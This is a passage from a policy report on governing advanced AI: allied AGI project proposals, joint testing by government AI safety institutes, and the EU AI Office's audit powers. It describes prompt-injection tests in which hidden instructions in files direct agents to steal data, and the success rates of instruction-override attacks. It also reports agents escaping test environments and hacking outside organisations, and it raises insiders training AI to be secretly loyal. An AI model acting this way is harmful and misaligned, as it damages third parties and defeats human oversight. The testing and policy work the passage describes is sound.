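MacAskill compares the allied project with three alternatives, the first of which is a project run by the US government alone. His main worry about a US-only project is dictatorship, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why. Whoever governs the first AGI project decides what the AI will obey. If the AI then improves fast enough, the project could overpower every other government and become a world government in practice. With several democracies in charge, the others could resist if one turned authoritarian.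 Allies would also bring money, researchers and chips, which could lengthen the lead over rivals. But they would slow decisions down and give more people access to secrets. The protection against dictatorship depends on the allies having real power, and the proposed voting rules would give them little.

If private companies continued to develop advanced AI under regulation, several of them would keep racing each other. A joint project is more likely to have no rivals, so it could take more time to address safety problems, and governments could help it guard against theft. But a monopoly is easier to abuse and may produce fewer new ideas.

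A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than one led by the United States and more likely to include China, which would reduce the danger of a race or a war. But MacAskill thinks it would be much less feasible. It would need more concessions to authoritarian governments, and a Security Council veto could stop it from acting.

MacAskill tentatively concludes that an allied project is the most desirable of the feasible options. Nobody has governed a technology this way before, and he worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. He has also become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI-driven software improvements will speed up progress only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI reliably do what they intend. Either would weaken the case for such an unusual institution.

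### Belfield's allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies, alongside an international agency and an agreement on chips. The partnership would follow the model of the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied governments share costs with the United States and a private company, Lockheed Martin, leads the work. Allies that pay more get more of the technology and earlier access. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

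| | What they would contribute | What they would control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US government | Money, land, permits, energy and security | Final decisions and the security of the data centres |
| Allied governments | Money, chipmaking, researchers and electricity | No vote, but they would be consulted and could leave |
| Companies | Chips, staff, expertise and capital | Technical work under contract, with a share of the profits |

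The partners would begin by ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance and training one model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster every one or two years. Chipmakers would then sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to it alone. Other companies could still train models, but only on older chips, so Belfield's proposal would not need MacAskill's ban. Members could use the finished models through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country could receive copies.

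Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities, using personal judgement rather than measurement. The partnership comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility.

The cost argument for such a partnership has weakened since 2024. Belfield expected a training run of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP around 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be an enormous gamble for even the largest company. Companies now invest on that scale every year without one.

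### What a single project could do for safety

Miles Brundage warns in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that competition is already driving AI developers to cut corners and could lead to a catastrophic accident, misuse or violent conflict. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what a project under direct US government control could do differently, without taking a position on whether there should be one.

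The main advantage of a US-led project would be a single set of danger thresholds at which work must stop. A company that stops alone may fall behind. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A project with no domestic rivals would not have to choose between keeping its safeguards and falling behind.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the developers would have to present a "safety case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. They would do this before training, after the main stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems. A civilian board of technical experts would vote on each safety case, and the project could go on only with a supermajority. Congress would give the board the legal power to refuse approval.

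Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. The staff would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and a separate audit team would assess the quality of the safety work.

Nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project would probably have to pause. It might be unwilling to pause if its leaders believed China was close behind. Congress could also pass laws imposing many of the same checks and thresholds on several competing companies. The case for a single project therefore depends on whether regulators could enforce those laws, and whether one project would stop when several companies would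 not.

### Too much power in one place

MacAskill's colleagues Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson reached nearly the opposite conclusion in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain.

Rival developers have the expertise to notice wrongdoing in one another's systems and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models to stay in business, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A single project could instead keep its best systems for itself. It would work closely with the White House, and a few insiders could more easily train the AI to be secretly loyal to them. In the worst case, they could use the AI to take over the government.

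A joint project could have rules against this. Several companies could compete to sell access to its models, outsiders could examine its risk assessments, and allied governments could withhold their parts of the key. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a powerful project could ignore or reverse such rules, while companies in a competitive market must keep selling to survive. *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that having several projects would ease much of the concern.

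Belfield answers that power is already concentrated, because only four or five very large companies, and the developers that depend on them for compute, can work at the frontier. But going from four projects to one would still remove the last competitors. The objection about concentrated power applies more strongly to Belfield's partnership than to MacAskill's plan, because allies would have no votes in the partnership and all its data centres would be in the United States.

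### Theft and China's response

A single project should be harder to steal from than several, because there would be fewer security systems to defend, and intelligence agencies could help protect it. But it would also be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Belfield cites the case of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the American atomic bomb project. Strict vetting and windowless secure offices would reduce the risk, but they would drive away some of the researchers the project needs. A theft from a joint project could expose the work of all its members.

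China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson add that governments that justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a long lead.

MacAskill would offer China shares in the project, but China would have to accept an American majority and limits on its own AI training. That is a poor offer for a country with its own chips and advanced developers. Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, but would send it edited risk assessments and test results. Including allies could also make the project look less threatening, since persuading them all to join a secret attack would be difficult. This might reassure Beijing somewhat, but China would still be falling behind in a technology it considers vital.

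### What the allies could threaten

The allies' strongest leverage is their supply of chips and the machines that make them. They could withhold these from the United States, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project. MacAskill admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was near. Belfield doubts that a rival project would be very credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence.

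This leverage may also be shrinking. In December 2026 President Trump broke ground on a large expansion of TSMC's factories in Arizona, according to the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026). The Netherlands could still threaten to withhold ASML's new chip-printing machines, but that would not affect the chips American companies already own. The allies would therefore do best to negotiate early and together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

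### Whether the companies would join

MacAskill hopes to attract companies with contracts, shares and training runs larger than they could afford alone. The company that won the contract would do well, but a company that lost would need permission to continue its most important work and would have no vote on whether to grant it.

Belfield thinks that buying the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars and that seizing them would meet fierce legal and political opposition, so the companies must be able to profit as partners. Priority access to new chips would put pressure on companies that stayed out of the project. The US government might also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute how far this power extends. The companies could afford to resist as long as investors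 kept funding their data centres.

### American policy in 2026

The US government is not pursuing either plan. Its website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI that the United States will win. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House announced the order and accord in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The government's framework for testing models is voluntary, and in August the government would not disclose its contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

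Two recent initiatives are closer to a national project than to an allied one. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Federal agencies have also committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up research in 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That sum is about 0.5% of a year's capital spending on AI, and the mission is meant to help scientists, not to build AGI.

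The United States cooperates with allies on supply chains through Pax Silica, but that agreement gives those allies no say over how American companies develop AI. Under both proposals, the United States would share its most advanced AI with its allies, the opposite of what it did in June with Anthropic's models.

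## Government institutes that test models and fund safety research together

The United States works with other governments on how to test advanced AI. In November 2024, government bodies from ten members met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The institutes have since tested several models together, and three of them help fund a shared programme of safety research.

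### A forum without a budget

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has very little structure. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes it as a forum for technical experts. The members plan to advance research, develop common testing methods, agree on how to interpret results and involve countries at all levels of development. The statement is not a treaty and creates no legal entity, secretariat, budget or voting rule, so the network depends on whatever staff and money each institute chooses to contribute.

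The American institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, was the first chair. NIST's launch announcement left the details of governance for members to discuss. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), funders had committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes. This was the sum of six separate pledges, from agencies of three governments and from three private funders, rather than a common fund. It counted only one year of the annual payments that Australia and South Korea had promised. The largest pledge for that year, $3.8 million, came from USAID, the American aid agency, which the US government closed in 2025.

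In December 2025 the members changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex noted the missing word in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

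The American government's reasons for taking part had also changed. At the launch it talked about managing risks and avoiding a patchwork of rules. By February 2026 its stated aims were to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The new name probably made it easier for Washington to stay. It also fits the work, because the joint exercises had always been about how to measure AI.

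### The joint exercises

The network has published three joint exercises, and Singapore and South Korea have since run one of their own. There seems to have been no fourth network-wide exercise by early December 2026.

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | What they tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading comprehension and knowledge in 14 languages |
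| February 2025 | Every member except the United States | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Every member except the United States | Two unnamed models for leaks and fraud, two for hacking | AI agents, in nine languages for leaks and fraud |
| January 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three unnamed models | Whether agents leak data in routine tasks |

The United States took part in only the first exercise, although the hacking tests in the third used software from the American institute.

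### Different scores for the same model

In the first exercise, three institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the same set of school maths problems. Singapore's institute at first recorded the lowest score, 89.9%, more than five points below the highest. The three teams compared their code and the model's answers, and found differences in how their software picked out the final answer and in how much text the model could write while reasoning. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the mistakes it first counted against the model came from the test itself.

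For the reading comprehension test, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions. The model scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining its instructions. All three scores are valid, because a low-effort test shows roughly what a casual user would get, while a test with carefully refined instructions comes closer to showing what the model can do. The latter kind of test matters more for dangerous abilities, since a determined attacker will also refine the instructions.

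### Translation and automated graders

The second exercise tested whether two models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. The institutes translated all or some of a set of almost 700 English prompts into nine languages. The prompts covered crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third model graded the answers, and people checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by the human grades, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. The largest gaps were in attempts to override instructions, which succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

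Automated and human grades differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. These averages understate how often the automated grader missed harmful answers. The Japanese institute compared human and automated grades for 800 answers to one group of prompts. People judged 111 of them unacceptable, but the automated grader accepted 59 of those. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. Its rejections were therefore reliable on this sample, but a tester who relied on its approvals would have missed more than half of the harmful answers.

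The model often opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice, and the grader treated the warning as enough. In one French test, the model was told to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It refused to reveal the password but added that the password was not "Delta012", and the grader still judged that the secret was safe.

The human reviewers also disagreed with one another. The French and English versions of one answer both described ways to disable copyright protection, but only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. When a model repeated a password by accident, the reviewer of the Chinese answers counted this as a successful attack but the reviewer of the English ones did not. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly on several answers, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the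 mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

Small translation errors and differences in local law could change what a prompt tested. In Malay, a request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent. Some prompts tried to get the models to infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems, but that copyright had expired in Canada, where the reviewers of the Cantonese answers worked.

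### Testing agents

An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, for example by reading files or sending emails. In the third exercise, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were ordinary, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was risky only if the agent was careless, for example if it posted a list of messages that included a password.

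The agents did badly, with one passing 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23% (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The two automated graders were less reliable than in the previous exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Some disagreements were about the grading rules. If an agent began a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, human graders failed it for having started, while some automated graders passed it because it had not finished.

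A model can also appear safe because it lacks skill. Agents were sometimes harder to trick with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied these results suspected that the models were worse at following Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. Translation also caused technical failures. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could stop working.

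The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office also tested two open models on hacking. The models had ten attempts at each of 119 security puzzles. The choice of puzzles affected the results most. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced one model's success rate but had little effect on the other's.

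Whether a model solved a puzzle often depended on luck. Of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 39. A single attempt would therefore be unreliable for about half the puzzles. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five may be a reasonable minimum for tests like these. The testers also found signs of faults in the test computers, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The puzzles could still be solved in other ways, but the scores may understate what the models could do.

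### The same test in two countries

The exercise by Singapore and South Korea is the best check so far on whether two governments would reach the same verdict. Each institute ran the same 11 scenarios, such as handling refunds or setting up accounts for new staff, ten times with each of three models, for a total of 660 runs. A run was "fully safe" if the agent met every safety condition that applied.

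| Model | Fully safe in Singapore's runs | Fully safe in South Korea's runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 57% | 35% |
| B | 36% | 14% |
| C | 14% | 3% |

The institutes ranked the models in the same order but disagreed on how safe each one was. If a regulator required at least half of the runs to be fully safe, Model A would pass in Singapore and fail in South Korea. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and the software around the models. For example, each institute used another AI model to play the customer or colleague, and these simulated people sometimes invented details or made extra requests.

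In the South Korean runs, 82% of Model C's safety conditions never applied, because the agent failed before reaching the step where it could have leaked anything. Counting those conditions as passes would have made Model C look like the safest model when it was the weakest.

The two teams tried to make grading more objective by replacing broad questions with narrow ones, such as whether any email contained a password. People checked a tenth of the runs and still disagreed with the automated grader on 18% of the safety judgements in both countries. The grader often treated reading sensitive data as a leak, even when the agent hadn't shared it with anyone.

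### From exercises to common methods

The members have begun to turn these lessons into common methods. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions they had not settled, such as how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities.

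More detailed guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* (2026), from the network now known by the initials NAAIMES, advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way. They may vary the instructions and settings to find out the most each model can do, because instructions that suit one model may not suit another. It also recommends recording every change and comparing automated grades with human ones on a representative sample.

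But the guidance covers only automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out agents and attempts to break safeguards, which were the subjects of the second and third exercises. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an institute could follow all of it and still not know whether a score is cause for concern. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

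### Why an exercise is not an audit

The joint exercises were meant mainly to improve the tests, and they were not audits. An audit determines whether a system or its developer meets a standard, and the exercises had no standard to meet. The first two used models that anyone could already download, so the institutes needed no special permission and could not have influenced the decision to release them. In the second, the institutes named both models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but did not reveal which score belonged to which. A hospital choosing between the two could not use the results, and neither developer faced any consequence. The third exercise also tested a closed model, which its developer does not let others download, but the institutes withheld its name.

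Anonymity makes it easier for governments to take part, because none has to criticise another country's leading company. It also removes the pressure that publicity would put on developers.

The American and British institutes came closer to an audit when they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They ran "separate but complementary tests" of its biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). A copy of the institutes' summary on the Longterm Wiki states that they had access for a limited period and shared their findings with Anthropic.

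The institutes tested an unreleased frontier model, but Anthropic had chosen to allow it, and neither institute had the power to stop the release. A month later, Hersey (2024) noted in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that the United Kingdom seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to submit their models. The EU's AI Office, a member of the network, has legal powers over developers, but they come from EU law and the network cannot use them.

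The exercises are still useful preparation for audits. A developer facing a fine over a failed test would challenge the translation, settings and grader, and the results from Singapore and South Korea suggest it would often have a good case.

### The Alignment Project

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The British institute launched a fund for this research, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It then awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and planned a second round, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

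UK AISI's list of other funders includes the Canadian and Australian institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, charities and investors. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also get computing time from Amazon, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. If the first 60 projects received the whole £27 million, they would average £450,000 each, enough to pay a small team for a year or two.

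This is a joint mission in a loose sense. It is much less ambitious than the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues outlined, because it funds separate projects instead of bringing researchers together in one place. The whole fund is less than a tenth of the estimated compute cost of one frontier training run. But it made its first grants about seven months after launch, and it needed no treaty. It does not seem to have published any results, and it is too early to judge the research.

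OpenAI provides about a fifth of the research funding, and both it and other funders sell the kind of systems that the research is meant to make safer. Companies may be more willing to adopt methods they helped pay for, but they also have a reason to prefer research that doesn't delay their products. The government institutes should therefore keep control over which projects get funded.

### What rivals could safely share

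The governments in these projects are all on fairly good terms. Rivals such as the United States and China also have an interest in preventing accidents and misuse, and their researchers already work together on AI. But a government may fear that joint safety research would help the other side build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that the danger depends on the topic and describes four risks: joint work could advance dangerous abilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

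The table shows how these risks apply to two testing topics: how to check automated graders against human ones, and whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Risk | Checking automated graders | Testing for help with biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advancing dangerous abilities | Low, though developers can also use better graders to train models | High, because instructions that bring out a model's full ability would also help an attacker |
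| Helping the rival | Low, because researchers can use older models that both sides already have | Moderate, because the results show which models and methods work best |
| Exposing sensitive information | Low, because the questions can be public | High, because the questions and answers show which steps experts consider difficult |
| Giving an opportunity for harm | Low, because each side can work on its own computers | High, because a partner would learn which safeguards fail |

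Rivals could therefore jointly publish a method for checking graders, including the questions and the code. For biological weapons, they could probably agree on how to report a result, such as how many times to run a test and how to state the uncertainty, while each side kept its questions and answers secret. But then neither side could check the other's result.

Even close allies keep some of this information to themselves. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute sets out principles for reporting tests. It favours being open about aims and methods but withholding both data on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats and details of successful attacks on safeguards.

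Much alignment research falls between the two topics in the table. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer, began partly as safety research. It also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A method that makes a model better follow its developer's intentions is valuable to any developer, including a rival's army. But each country is safer if the other's AI does not escape control, so some governments may be willing to share such methods anyway.

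Verifying what another state is doing with AI is a more promising topic for joint research, because both sides need to trust the methods before they can rely on an agreement. The research would still need care, because engineers who design a device together to monitor a data centre will learn something about how to deceive it, and each side will worry that the other has hidden a weakness in it.

Most of the network's joint work has used public questions and models that were already available, so including China would pose little technical risk. The obstacles are mainly political, since the United States describes the network partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence. In the second exercise, the Australian team graded the Mandarin answers.

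## The European AI Office as an auditor with legal powers

The European AI Office took part in the joint exercises as a volunteer, but EU law lets it demand access to a company's model, and the company risks a fine if it refuses. The Office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the EU's AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer deals with one authority instead of one in each of the 27 member countries. This arrangement is the clearest existing case of a multilateral audit with penalties. The Office has had these powers since 2 August 2026, and by 6 December it had not announced an evaluation of any model.

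### Which models fall under the strictest rules

The AI Act applies to any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. Every developer must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would pass that threshold in about three days. By the estimates given earlier, training Grok 4 took 50 times the threshold amount, and training Apertus took about two-thirds of it.

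A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no serious risk despite exceeding the training-compute threshold. The European Commission can also add models below the threshold, based on test results, the number of users or access to tools. It may need to, because distillation can make small models very capable. More models exceed the threshold every year, and even training runs ten times above it are no longer rare, so the Office probably has more models to watch than it can examine closely.

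Developers of these models must also test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. The Act sets no pass mark for the tests. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

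### From notification to a fine

Suppose a Californian company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion is training a model for sale in Europe. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the training will use more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

If the Office later doubts the company's safety work, it can ask for documents and explanations. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores the first request gets a second and then risks a fine. False or misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

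If the answers are not enough, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's weights and the computers that host it, up to the full access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company turn off logs that would record what the testers do, because the company could use them to learn the test questions and train the model to pass.

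Before appointing experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or any of its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence but narrows the choice, since the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models often work with the companies that build them. The Commission can appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, with no more than three from any country. The panel can also alert the Office to a systemic risk, which is one of the grounds for an evaluation.

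After an evaluation, the Commission can require a company to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, give it access to the file and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The company can then appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

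The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). For the Californian company, 3% of €40 billion is €1.2 billion, roughly the low end of the compute cost Bengio and colleagues expect for a next-generation training run. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of it.

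The maximum fine is the same for refusing access as for breaking the safety rules. Refusal is much easier to prove because it doesn't require agreement on what a test score means, so the first fines may be for withholding information rather than for building an unsafe model. A company that feared what testers would find might prefer paying €1.2 billion to giving them access, so the power to keep its model off the market is probably the stronger threat.

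### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not postpone the powers over general-purpose models, which the European Commission confirmed would start on 2 August.

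The amendment gave the Office more power over AI systems, the finished products that people use. It now has sole authority over most products that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. In these cases its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs the officials, national authorities must help them and may call in the police.

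The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. For a company with €40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €5.5 million a day. The Office can recover the cost of its enforcement work from companies that broke the rules, while the EU budget covers the rest.

These inspections stop at the EU's borders. For a model that runs in Tennessee, the Office depends on the access that the company provides.

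### The code of practice

The Act describes developers' duties in broad terms. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it, while other companies have the same duties but must show compliance in another way.

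Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, were not among the first signatories.

Under the safety chapter, independent evaluators must test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. The company can skip the outside tests only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. After release, the company must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

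The company chooses these evaluators, much as it chooses its financial auditors, whereas experts appointed under the Act work for the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups argue that the most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. This is a fair criticism of the code, but the Commission already has the legal power to check many of these claims and needs the staff to do so.

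### The first requests

The Office's powers took effect just after two serious incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic then said its models had broken into three other organisations during testing.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv reported that the Commission would not name the companies and had also asked more than 30 developers how they comply with copyright rules.

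On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

In October the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office considered insufficient. In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, as Uuk recounts.

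Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, required measures or fines against any developer.

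### Models that companies keep to themselves

The proceedings would test whether the Act covers what happened, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised when it first reported the case. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble, quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), also excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing outside the Office's authority.

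The Commission also has arguments on its side. The Act requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has broken into another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that was already on sale in Europe when it was tested. According to Stanciuc, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Only a court ruling will settle whether these arguments work.

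The answer matters most for models that companies use but don't sell. A developer could spend months using its strongest model to write code and design the next one, and the Office might have no clear right to examine that model until it reached European customers. MacAskill considers models that can automate AI research especially dangerous, and a company would use them internally in this way.

### Staff and expertise

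Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days later, the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

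If all 38 are added to the original 40, the total is 78. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The July amendment requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the annual budget. The Office also has to recruit on civil-service pay in a field where companies offer far more.

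A small team can still do useful work by examining a few models closely and hiring outside experts for the rest. But reliable scores were hard to get even in the joint exercises, and an investigation that could end in a billion-euro fine will need much more care.

### Market access as a lever

The fines and recalls work because companies want to sell to about 450 million Europeans. A company can avoid the rules by keeping its products out of the EU, and some have done so. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images in the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave no rights to companies or developers based in the EU.

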